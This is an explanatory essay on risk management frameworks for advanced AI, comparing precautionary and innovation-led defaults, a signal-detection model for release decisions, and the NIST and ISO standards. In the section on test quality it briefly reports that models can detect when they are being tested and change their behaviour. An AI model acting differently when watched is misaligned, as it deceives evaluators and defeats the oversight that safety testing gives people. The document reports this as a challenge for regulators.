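# Risk management frameworks for advanced AI: precautionary and innovation-led approaches

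## Risk management and the two approaches to AI rules

Risk management frameworks for advanced AI are the laws, technical standards and company policies that determine which AI systems a developer may build and release, what evidence is required beforehand, and who must provide it. They are written by governments, standards bodies and the companies that build the most capable models. Most use a similar procedure for finding and reducing risks, but they differ on what to do when that procedure gives no clear answer, as often happens with a new technology.

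A precautionary approach restricts a technology before anyone has proved harm, and it often requires the developer to show that the technology is safe. An innovation-led approach allows the technology by default and intervenes once someone has demonstrated harm, so the regulator or the victim must provide the proof. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, because the side that bears it loses if neither side can prove its case.

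### The risk management cycle

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Risk management is the cycle of identifying risks, estimating them, judging whether they are acceptable, reducing them and monitoring what remains. Suppose, for example, a company wants to release a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

The staff begin by listing the ways the chatbot could hurt someone. It might give a wrong dose, miss a dangerous combination of two drugs, or tell a suicidal user how much of something is lethal. They then estimate each harm. For wrong doses, testers put 2,000 realistic questions to the chatbot, and pharmacists find 4 of the answers dangerous. At that rate, if users ask a million questions a month, the chatbot gives 2,000 dangerous answers a month. Most people will notice the mistake or check with a doctor. If one in a hundred follows the bad advice and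 comes to harm, the chatbot injures 20 people a month.

To decide whether that estimate is acceptable, the company needs a risk threshold, a level of estimated harm that triggers a safeguard or a halt. If the threshold is 5 injuries a month, the chatbot exceeds it, so the engineers add a filter that sends risky dosing questions to a pharmacist. New tests show that the filter stops nine dangerous answers in ten, which leaves a residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place) of 2 injuries a month. Since this is below the threshold, the company releases the product and monitors its use. It may learn from complaints that parents ask about doses for infants, which the testers never tried. The staff then add this new harm to the list and return to the first step.

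The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review commissioned by the UK government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives much the same advice for general-purpose AI. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, the recommended practices include threat modelling (working out how a system could cause harm), capability evaluations (testing whether a model can do dangerous things) and incident reporting. The review advises developers to layer several methods rather than rely on any one of them.

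In the chatbot example, only one of the two crucial numbers came from a test, and even that one is imprecise. Finding 4 bad answers in a sample of 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to about 10 in 2,000. The other number, the one user in a hundred who comes to harm, was a guess. If the true figure is one in ten, the residual risk is 20 injuries a month and the company should not have released the product.

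### When the probability is unknown

The problem is much worse for rare disasters. Suppose analysts believe that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that somebody will use a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time) to kill 10,000 people. That is 10 expected deaths a year, which a regulator can weigh against the model's benefits. But if the analysts admit that the probability could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the figure ranges from 0.1 to 100 expected deaths a year, or from negligible to alarming. Experience narrows this range only slowly, because even if the true chance is 1 in 100 a year, ten years will pass without the disaster about 90% of the time.

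In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) takes up a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can name the outcomes but not the probabilities. Uncertainty can arise because an event has no precedent, because the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can foresee, or because too many factors affect the result. Sunstein counts AI as a possible case of uncertainty, and asks rhetorically whether the chance of it producing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

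A regulator often knows at least the range of possible costs and benefits, which may be enough to make a decision. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth having. Likewise, if a use of AI would cost society $500 million and bring at least $600 million in benefits, a ban is a mistake. This method, called breakeven analysis, stops working when the ranges overlap. For example, it can't settle a case where both the costs and the benefits might be anything from zero to $900 billion. Sunstein thinks that such pure cases are rare in regulation but that some exist now. In those cases the default rule determines the outcome, which is why people argue so hard over defaults.

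### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle originated in West German environmental policy in the 1970s. The economist Kim Kaivanto has counted more than twenty definitions of it since then. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) sorts the main ones by how much they require.

The standard text of the weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The governments at Rio agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off "cost-effective measures". The declaration does not specify who bears the burden of proof. In practice, a regulator acting under it has to identify a credible threat and a sensible remedy, but does not have to prove that the product causes the harm. Such a regulator could require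 the chatbot's filter on the basis of the 4 dangerous answers in 2,000, without waiting for a patient to be poisoned.

The strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an organization that links science with the public interest, convened 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin. The statement in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and does not mention cost. It also moves the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of the activity, who must "vouch for its harmlessness", according to SEHN's accompanying explanation.

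The Wingspread group objected to the risk management cycle itself. Its members thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove the damage afterwards. The chatbot calculation supports their objection, because the harm to infants counted as zero until a parent complained.

The Wingspread statement does not specify how much proof would satisfy the strong form. As Sunstein (2003) remarks in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, everything depends on what the party with the burden must show. He borrows a classification from the law professor Richard Stewart. In its strictest version, regulators prohibit an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". A careful company could sometimes meet that test. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth,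 called for a harsher standard in 2002, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that such activities should not go ahead "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Read literally, as Kaivanto points out, this requires 100% certainty, which is more than a criminal conviction requires. Neither the medicine chatbot nor aspirin would meet this standard.

### The innovation principle and permissionless innovation

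The innovation principle began as European industry's reply to all this. In 2013 the chief executives of twelve companies proposed it to the EU's leaders. The companies, which included the chemicals maker BASF, together spent €21 billion a year on research, according to the World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014). In their letter, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Looking for real transparency* (2013), the executives complained that "the avoidance of technological risk" was displacing a proper balance. They made the seemingly modest request that legislators considering a precautionary law also take full account of its impact on innovation.

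Two years later, BusinessEurope's *Better Framework for Innovation* (2015), a joint statement with two other industry bodies, extended the principle to every EU policy or regulatory proposal, whose impact on innovation should be "fully assessed and addressed". The industry bodies also wanted legislators to compare the risks of a new product with those of the alternatives, including leaving things as they are. Kaivanto sees two possible readings of "addressed". It could mean that officials must count the benefits society forgoes when a rule blocks a harmless product or, more strongly, that they must prevent every negative effect on innovation, regardless of what the rule would have protected.

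On the milder reading, nobody has to prove a product safe or dangerous. The regulator has to show that it considered the drawbacks of restriction, but it does not have to reach a particular decision. Critics worry that this requirement is too loose. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Innovation principle trap* (2018) argues that companies can easily claim harm to "innovation" when nobody has defined the word, and can use the claim to weaken protective rules.

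So far, the innovation principle seems to be a weaker instrument than either camp expected. *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, examined 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025, the documents in which officials estimate what a proposed law will do. Only 40 (18%) explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation, compared with 35% in an earlier count for 2017–2018. Commission staff are not required to follow its guidance on the subject, whereas the precautionary principle is in the EU treaties. The innovation principle may still have shaped individual laws, and Kaivanto reports that it guided the drafting of the EU AI Act.

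Permissionless innovation is a bolder idea, and its best-known advocate is the American policy analyst Adam Thierer. In a 2016 definition that Kaivanto quotes, Thierer holds that experiments with new technologies should be legal by default "unless a compelling case can be made" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) applies the idea to AI and compares it to the presumption of innocence. Under this standard, a plausible story about harm is not enough, and critics must prove the risk with a cost-benefit analysis that includes the benefits a restriction would destroy.

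Thierer prefers ex post rules, which apply after harm or release, to ex ante rules, which apply before release. Under this approach, injured users can sue, agencies can recall products, and consumer protection law still applies. The medicine chatbot would go on sale without prior approval, and the company would pay for the injuries it caused. Thierer's main reason is that people learn by trying. A regulator who writes rules in advance will guard against some harms that never happen and miss others that nobody imagined, like the infant doses.

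Thierer favors the innovation-led approach but accepts the most extreme precautionary controls where harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". His examples are autonomous weapons and perhaps some police profiling software. Because the list uses "or", a literal reading would include harms that are catastrophic but improbable, which are the kind people fear from frontier models. But Thierer also insists that hypothetical risks are not enough. So for the most capable models, he and moderate defenders of precaution disagree mainly about how much evidence makes a hypothetical catastrophe credible.

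### Can precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection to strong precaution is Sunstein's argument that the principle gives no direction. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. A rule against taking any unproven risk therefore forbids every option, including both the product and a ban on it.

The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a short version of Sunstein's argument, opens with arsenic in American drinking water. A lax limit might in the worst case have caused over 100 deaths a year, which is a reason for precaution, but strict limits also carry risks. They cost money, heavy spending can itself damage health, and people may switch to something more dangerous. Similarly, if a regulator keeps the chatbot off the market, some patients will ask a pharmacist, but others will ask a stranger on an internet forum or guess. Sunstein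 thinks people overlook these risks because losses from a new thing are more vivid than the benefits they never received.

One reply is that the objection does not defeat the weak form of the precautionary principle. Sunstein agrees, and calls the weak form sensible, though close to a truism. Regulators still have to match their response to the evidence. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify requiring companies to disclose the risk, and even stronger evidence might justify controls.

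A more ambitious reply defends a strong form of the precautionary principle for a limited set of cases. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein sets out in the 2024 article, asks the reader to choose between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot. The second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should surely take the second. This choice follows the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner, following John Rawls, would use the rule only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about the extra gains from the risky option, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The threat must also be realistic. These conditions remove the paralysis because the regulator then knows which of the competing risks to avoid. An article in Lawfare applies the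 same reasoning to AI, which it treats as a technology with uncertain costs and benefits and a meaningful risk of catastrophe.

Sunstein argues that the second condition seldom holds, because removing the worst cases from AI would also remove extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which people do care about. Maximin can also give silly results, such as forbidding a technology that might bring in $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Sunstein would therefore have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they give up by avoiding it. Regulators may be able to answer both questions even when they don't know the probabilities.

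This seems right, and it implies that Gardiner's conditions are easier to satisfy for some restrictions than for others, which the general debate tends to miss. They are hard to satisfy for a permanent ban on a frontier model, which might forfeit enormous benefits. They are much easier to satisfy for three more months of testing, which forfeits three months of those benefits.

### Can a regulator afford to wait?

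Waiting for proof has its own difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects are hard to know early because young technologies are still changing shape, and their effects become visible only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into economic and social life.

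If the chatbot's faults emerge after two years, hospitals may already have reorganized their help lines around it and let the staff go. Lawsuits can compensate some patients, but they cannot quickly restore the old help lines. Some AI releases cannot be reversed at all. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may hold a copy, and no court can recall them. Remedies after the fact do little against harms like these. They also depend on a defendant who can pay, and no company could pay many times over for 10,000 deaths.

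Defenders of the innovation-led approach can answer that the dilemma also makes early regulation difficult. If nobody knows enough at the start to regulate well, early rules will often be bad, and a ban on use prevents the experience that would improve them. Collingridge's own remedy was closer to this view than to strong precaution. He wanted societies to proceed by small, cheap trials and to avoid technologies they could not later change. A regulatory sandbox, a time-limited trial of a product under a regulator's supervision, follows the same logic.

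That answer works well for the medicine chatbot, which a company could offer in one town before offering it in fifty, but badly for a release that nobody can undo, because there may be no second trial. Whether a release can be undone therefore matters more to the choice of approach than whether it is new. So does the harm that would result from blocking a harmless product or allowing a harmful one.

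### Four questions for every framework

The labels "precautionary" and "innovation-led" are a poor guide to actual rules. A law may require extensive tests but give no one the power to act on the results, and a government that praises permissionless innovation may delay a release with a phone call. The answers to four questions describe a framework more accurately.

1. Who must prove what? The developer may have to show that a model is safe, or only that it followed a procedure or published a document. The regulator may have to show actual harm, or only a credible threat of it.
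2. When must they prove it? The evidence may be due before training, before release, at intervals afterwards, or only once someone has been hurt.
3. Against which threshold? It may be an estimated number of injuries, a dangerous capability that stands in for an estimate nobody can make, or a word such as "reasonable" that a court will have to interpret later.
4. Who can stop a release? It may be the company's own managers, a regulator, a minister or a judge, and the power is worth little if its holder learns of the danger only after the model is public.

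## When blocking or allowing is the better default: a decision model

A regulator who must decide on a release before the evidence is clear may mistakenly block a harmless product or allow a harmful one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice between acting early and waiting for conclusive data the "evidence dilemma". How readily the regulator should block a release depends on how bad each mistake would be, how likely harm was before testing, and how good the tests are. Kaivanto combines these quantities in a single formula from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with distinguishing signals from noise.

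### The formula

Suppose every AI product gets a score from safety tests, and a higher score means stronger evidence of harm. Harmless products score 0 on average and harmful ones score d′. Scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The number d′, called discriminability, measures how well the tests separate harmful products from harmless ones. If d′ is 0, the tests are no better than a coin toss. If d′ is 1, a randomly chosen harmful product outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 76% of the time, and if d′ is 3, about 98% of the time.

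The regulator picks a cutoff and blocks every product that scores above it. Finding the cutoff with the lowest expected cost takes three more numbers:

- B, the cost of a wrong block, is what society loses when the regulator blocks a harmless product instead of allowing it.
- R, the cost of a wrong release, is what society loses when the regulator allows a harmful product instead of blocking it.
- p, the prior probability of harm, is the chance that a product is harmful before anyone has tested it.

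In this notation, Kaivanto's optimal cutoff is

x* = (1/d′) × [ln(B/R) + ln((1 − p)/p) + d′²/2]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The cutoff falls, and the regulator blocks more, as wrong releases become costlier or harm becomes likelier. If the two mistakes cost the same and half of all products are harmful, the first two terms are zero and the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages.

The calculation has to include the side effects of the block itself. Kaivanto gives the example of CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Some of their replacements proved toxic in animal tests, and that harm counts against the ban. Injuries to patients who turn to an internet forum because they can't use the medicine chatbot count against blocking it in the same way.

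### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 1,000 products are harmful, so p is 10%, and a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong block. With d′ = 1, the terms in the brackets are ln(1/100) = −4.61, ln(9) = 2.20 and 0.5, which gives a cutoff of −1.91. The average harmless product scores 0, far above the cutoff, so the regulator blocks nearly all harmless products. The table compares this case with three others. The figures are illustrations calculated from the formula, not estimates for real AI systems.

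| Cost of a wrong release | d′ | Cutoff | Share of harmless products blocked | Share of harmful products caught | Expected cost per 1,000 products, in wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times a wrong block | 1 | −1.91 | 97% | 99.8% | 893 |
| 100 times a wrong block | 3 | 0.70 | 24% | 98.9% | 325 |
| Same as a wrong block | 1 | 2.70 | 0.35% | 4.5% | 99 |
| Same as a wrong block | 3 | 2.23 | 1.3% | 78% | 34 |

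With the weak tests, a regulator's default determines almost all of its decisions, so two regulators who disagree about costs will run nearly opposite policies. The cautious one blocks 97% of the harmless products, and the permissive one allows more than 95% of the harmful ones. Testing barely lowers the cost for either. Blocking all 1,000 products untested would cost the cautious regulator 900, compared with 893 with testing, and allowing them all untested would cost the permissive regulator 100, compared with 99.

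With the better tests, the regulators disagree much less. The cautious one now approves three-quarters of the harmless products, and the permissive one blocks most of the harmful ones. Expected losses fall by nearly two-thirds for both. So even people who disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be have a common interest in better tests.

Current tests for the most dangerous capabilities seem closer to the weak case. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the review, reports that major developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the same review, reports that models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behavior. A model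 that behaves well only during tests lowers d′, no matter how many tests the developer runs.

### Red, green and amber

Kaivanto uses the formula to work out when a regulator should act without waiting for more evidence. If the best cutoff is so low that practically any test result would lead to a block, the regulator should block without waiting for the result. He calls this a red light and identifies it with the weak precautionary principle. If the cutoff is so high that practically any product would pass, the light is green, as under the weak innovation principle. In the amber range between the two, the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

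The amber range is wide. In Kaivanto's illustration, a red light requires a rule that would block about 99.6% of harmless products, so even the cautious regulator who blocks 97% is still in the amber range. Good tests make it very hard to justify a red light, which means ignoring the results. With a 10% prior, a wrong release has to be about 16 times as bad as a wrong block to justify a red light when d′ = 0.2, about 210 times as bad when d′ = 1, and about 2.3 million times as bad when d′ = 3.

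If the tests are worthless, there is no amber range. With a 10% prior, the regulator should block everything if a wrong release is more than nine times as bad as a wrong block, and allow everything if it is less. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain political polarization. People who distrust scientists and regulators treat d′ as zero, so a modest disagreement about how much worse one error is than the other leads some of them to demand a shutdown of AI development and others to demand an end to all restrictions.

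Bounded trials, such as offering the medicine chatbot in one town first, suit the amber range because they limit the damage from a wrong release. They also let the regulator learn more about the costs and the quality of the tests, and let the company change the product before a wider release.

Kaivanto thinks this works for particular applications but not for the general-purpose models underneath them. A regulator can list the main ways a medicine chatbot might fail, but nobody can list everything that careless or malicious users might do with a general-purpose model, alone or combined with other tools, so the regulator cannot estimate B and R. Some models also run on users' own computers and spread easily across borders, which makes a trial hard to contain. A developer could still limit early access to a few vetted users, which would cap the damage for a while but reveal little about what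 malicious users will do later.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula requires B and R to be finite and measurable on the same scale. Some people reject such trade-offs. They might hold that no economic gain could justify any risk of human extinction, or that no speculative harm could justify limiting a freedom. Kaivanto excludes these views, which he associates with the strong forms of both principles, and concedes that interest groups will also fight over the ordinary costs. But he makes the dispute more manageable by insisting that the regulator specify the restriction first, since B is much smaller for a short delay than for a permanent ban.

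The prior probability of harm is a bigger problem. If p in the first row of the table is 0.1% instead of 10%, the best rule blocks only 0.25% of harmless products instead of 97%, and catches 3.6% of harmful ones instead of 99.8%. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a new kind of catastrophe. Better tests help here too. With d′ = 3, the same change in the prior lowers the share of harmful products caught from 98.9% to 77%, a serious loss but not a reversal of policy.

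Kaivanto mostly treats the quality of the evidence as given, though he notes that companies can game research. But developers produce much of the evidence, and the rules affect how hard they look for harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a company that must divide its resources between making a product work and investigating whether it is harmful. The regulator can investigate only after launch, and can fine the company only with proof of harm. If the company expects the regulator to allow products whose harm is unknown, it has no reason to investigate, since finding harm would only bring a fine. If it expects the regulator to ban such products, it has a reason to investigate, since evidence about the harm might save the product, as long as the fine doesn't take all the profit.

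A government may therefore want to let the regulator ban products without proof, even where the expected harm is small and such bans would otherwise be inefficient, because the threat of a ban pushes companies to look for evidence about their products' risks. That evidence can then make precautionary bans less necessary. But where testing takes scarce resources away from innovation and regulators can investigate cheaply, Figueroa and colleagues assign most of the investigation to the regulator. Their results also apply mainly to products that companies cannot easily modify. A company can often retrain or filter a model that it hosts itself, so the analogy with AI is imperfect.

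The last assumption is that the regulator decides once, with the tests available that day. But a regulator can delay, and Kaivanto suggests adding the value of later evidence to the loss from a wrong release, because an irreversible release removes the chance to use that evidence. In the worked example, suppose that holding back all 1,000 products for a while would raise d′ from 1 to 3. If a wrong release causes 100 times as much loss as a wrong block, the delay is worthwhile even if it destroys 80% of the value of the harmless products that the regulator eventually approves. With the weaker tests, the regulator would have blocked almost all of those products. If the two mistakes cause equal losses, the delay is worthwhile only if it destroys less than about 7% of the products' value.

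"Wait and monitor" can therefore mean two policies. In the first case, the product should stay off the market during the wait, while in the second it should usually be on sale. Selling first and monitoring later makes sense only if the regulator can still withdraw the product, which is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights.

### Radical optionality

If better evidence is valuable to both sides, governments might do well to invest in it before settling the argument over defaults. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, propose a strategy of this kind. They want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now while building the ability to regulate well later.

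They start from four assumptions. AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. And the institutions that provide this oversight take years to build.

Winter and Bullock list measures that include confidential reports to government, public safety disclosures, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better pay for technical staff. They consider most of these very cheap for companies. They estimate that one abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. They also want better security against theft, because a government can no longer restrict a model once a foreign power has copied it. They prefer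 definitions that an agency can update. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on these measures, even if any given one has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. Defenders of precaution reason similarly that a small chance of affecting an enormous outcome justifies a large cost, but here taxpayers bear that cost instead of innovators. Winter and Bullock reject strict precaution partly because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. In Kaivanto's terms, that is a reason to choose a low p, but it is much weaker evidence about R, the harm from the rare technology that goes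 badly wrong.

### Adaptive regulation and bank-style buffers

Radical optionality mostly postpones restrictions, while adaptive regulation starts with a rule and builds in ways to change it. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, distinguish two kinds of adaptive regulation. In the planned kind, officials revisit the rule, as with American air-quality standards, which they must review every five years. In the intrinsic kind, the rule adjusts without a new decision by the regulator, which requires enough data to set the thresholds in advance. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest proposes something similar for AI, in which legislators pass laws now that start to apply automatically once AI has certain effects.

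Periodic review works best when mistakes are small enough to learn from. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for emerging technologies but treats extreme risks separately. For those, regulators should specify the worst outcomes and use scenarios to plan for them in advance. The paper also warns that companies may evade a rule or organize a backlash against it, so regulators need ways to cope with harm as well as prevent it.

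A more mechanical version comes from bank supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes similar buffers for the AI systems that developers use internally. The buffers are safeguards such as network isolation, limits on tools, slower deployment and independent audits, and their size depends on three measures:

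- Effective compute-at-risk multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Cumulative red-team hours count the time that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent team that can only send the model prompts count as 200.
- The alignment robustness score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

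The first measure is a rough substitute for the harm a wrong release would cause, and the other two indicate how much to trust the model's apparent safety. A powerful, poorly tested model would therefore face the strictest controls, as Kaivanto's formula also implies. Requirements would tighten across the industry when capabilities surge and relax when progress slows. A government coordinator would look for problems that no single company can see, such as a technique that defeats the safeguards of several developers at once.

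Mehta has not tested the scheme and admits it could give false assurance. Developers could manipulate the measures, as banks have done with their own risk estimates. Bank regulators responded by preventing a bank's estimate from falling below 72.5% of the standard one, and Mehta wants standard scoring tables for the same reason. However, AI capabilities change in weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. Central banks can also lend to failing banks to rescue them, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous model that has spread. The buffers seem useful for organizing information, but too uncertain to replace a judgment about an individual release.

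### Acting too late and acting too readily

Any strategy of preparing now and restricting later risks acting too late. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments wait for unmistakable risks before building capacity, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". But the restrictions themselves could also come too late, since Winter and Bullock would introduce them "if it ever becomes clear that regulation is needed".

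*Regulation of Emerging Risks*, a law article about fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles, explains why agencies often learn enough about a risk only when it is too late to regulate it. Agencies need a lot of information to justify a rule, so they wait. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and gains the political power to defeat the rule. The article proposes a temporary moratorium, during which the agency organizes experiments to learn about the risks. When a release can't be undone, this is better than waiting indefinitely, though a moratorium on a general-purpose model would also delay all its beneficial uses.

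Winter and Bullock offer their own partial answer in "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. Legislators could agree on the trigger before they know which company it will hurt. But someone still has to detect the trigger, and a test that misses most dangerous models will also activate the rule too late.

Libertarians have the opposite worry, that governments will use new powers simply because they have them. Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot rule out abuse. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting rules and technical staff are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Because of the threat of abuse, they still leave expanded emergency powers off their list. In their view, the US government has already appeared to abuse powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the AI company Anthropic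 over a contract dispute. Mehta worries that a hostile government could inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily, and proposes limits on how the data is used, judicial review and expiry dates for the coordinator's powers.

These limits are worth having, but they do not remove the conflict. Measures that only gather information are the hardest to abuse, but better information lowers the expected costs in Kaivanto's model only if the regulator can act on it. A government that wants to be able to stop dangerous releases must at some point give somebody a power that could also be used to stop harmless ones.

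## The general standards: NIST's framework and the ISO documents

Most organizations that try to manage AI risk start from general documents that give no outsider the power to stop a release. The main American one is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote it because Congress asked for such a framework in a 2020 law. Organizations may follow all, some or none of it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a parallel set of documents, some jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). All of these documents describe roughly the same risk management cycle, and none sets a risk threshold.

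### The four NIST functions in a hospital

The framework divides risk management into four functions. An organization assigns responsibilities (govern), works out what the system is for and whom it could hurt (map), tests it (measure), and acts on the results (manage). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks these functions into 72 desired outcomes, which organizations can pursue in almost any order.

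Suppose a hospital buys a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters hospital doctors write to explain a patient's diagnosis and drugs to the family doctor. The hospital sends 30,000 a year. All figures in this example are invented.

Under the **Govern** function, the chief medical officer takes responsibility for the decision to use the model, as NIST wants executives to do. Staff add the model to an inventory of the hospital's AI systems, train the doctors who will use it, and write a plan for what to do if the vendor's service fails.

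**Map.** The staff write down what the model is for (adult wards only, with a doctor reading and signing every draft) and what it might get wrong. It could invent a drug, leave out an allergy or mix up two patients. They also record that the vendor has not explained how it tested the model on medical text. They expect the model to save 5,000 hours of doctors' time a year, worth $500,000. The hospital then sets its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear, at 2 harmed patients a year, which is the number it estimates are harmed by summaries that doctors write unaided.

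**Measure.** Two doctors and a pharmacist who had no part in the project check 1,000 drafts based on old records, and find serious errors in 20. At that rate the model would produce 600 bad drafts a year. In a trial, doctors catch 85% of the errors before signing, which would leave 90 bad summaries a year. The hospital guesses that one bad summary in 30 harms a patient, so it expects 3 harmed patients a year.

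**Manage.** Three harmed patients is above the tolerance, so the hospital has to respond. It adds software that compares every drug in a draft with the pharmacy's records, which stops half the errors before a doctor sees them. The estimate falls to 1.5, and the chief medical officer approves the model. Six months later, the doctors have grown used to good drafts and read them less carefully.

| Stage | Bad drafts a year | Share doctors catch | Bad summaries signed | Patients harmed |
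|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 600 | 85% | 90 | 3 |
| With the drug check | 300 | 85% | 45 | 1.5 |
| Six months later | 300 | 70% | 90 | 3 |

The hospital is now back above its tolerance. NIST advises having someone ready to switch off a system that performs badly, but the staff may not notice the change. If they reread 1,000 signed summaries, they should expect to find about 3 bad ones instead of 1 or 2, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

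The most important number in the example is the tolerance, and NIST deliberately does not prescribe one. Given the same test results, a second hospital with a tolerance of 5 could use the model without the drug check, and both hospitals would have followed the framework.

NIST is stricter about the worst cases. It says that if a system is already causing severe harm or could cause a catastrophe, the organization should safely stop building and using it until the danger is under control. On its own, that is a precautionary rule. But the organization itself decides whether a risk is catastrophic, and NIST does not penalize it for deciding wrongly.

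### The generative AI profile and the pending revision

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST wrote the one for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in response to an executive order by President Biden. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including privacy leaks, harmful bias and easier cyberattacks. Two of them appear in the hospital example. One is confabulation, where a model confidently presents false content. NIST gives the example of a false patient summary that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis. The other is unhealthy relations between people and AI systems, such as the over-reliance that made the doctors careless.

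The profile covers only risks for which there was already empirical evidence and leaves out "speculative" risks from more advanced future systems. This keeps the list practical, but it can also become outdated quickly. On biological weapons, NIST cited research available at the time, which found that language models gave little more help than a search engine. By 2025, major developers could no longer rule out that their models gave meaningful help.

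NIST is now revising the framework, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, which gives no release date. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice above the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Version 1.0 has a whole category on workforce diversity, so the edits will be noticeable, but these deletions would not add the missing threshold.

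NIST has been adding supporting material for the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. That summer it published a draft method for organizations to build their own AI tests, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). It also drafted templates for public documentation of AI systems, which it plans to hand to a standards body, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) explains. The hospital's monitoring problem remains unsolved. In March, NIST (2026) listed as open questions how often to monitor a deployed system and how monitoring relates to auditing.

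### The ISO documents and what a certificate shows

ISO 31000, last revised in 2018, gives guidelines for managing any kind of risk in any organization. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies those guidelines to AI. It adds sources of risk common in AI systems, such as a lack of transparency, and suggests whom to consult, from suppliers to affected communities. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organization runs its AI work.

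Only ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate, because it contains requirements that an auditor can check, while the other two contain guidance. ISO does not issue certificates itself, so companies hire separate certification bodies to audit them.

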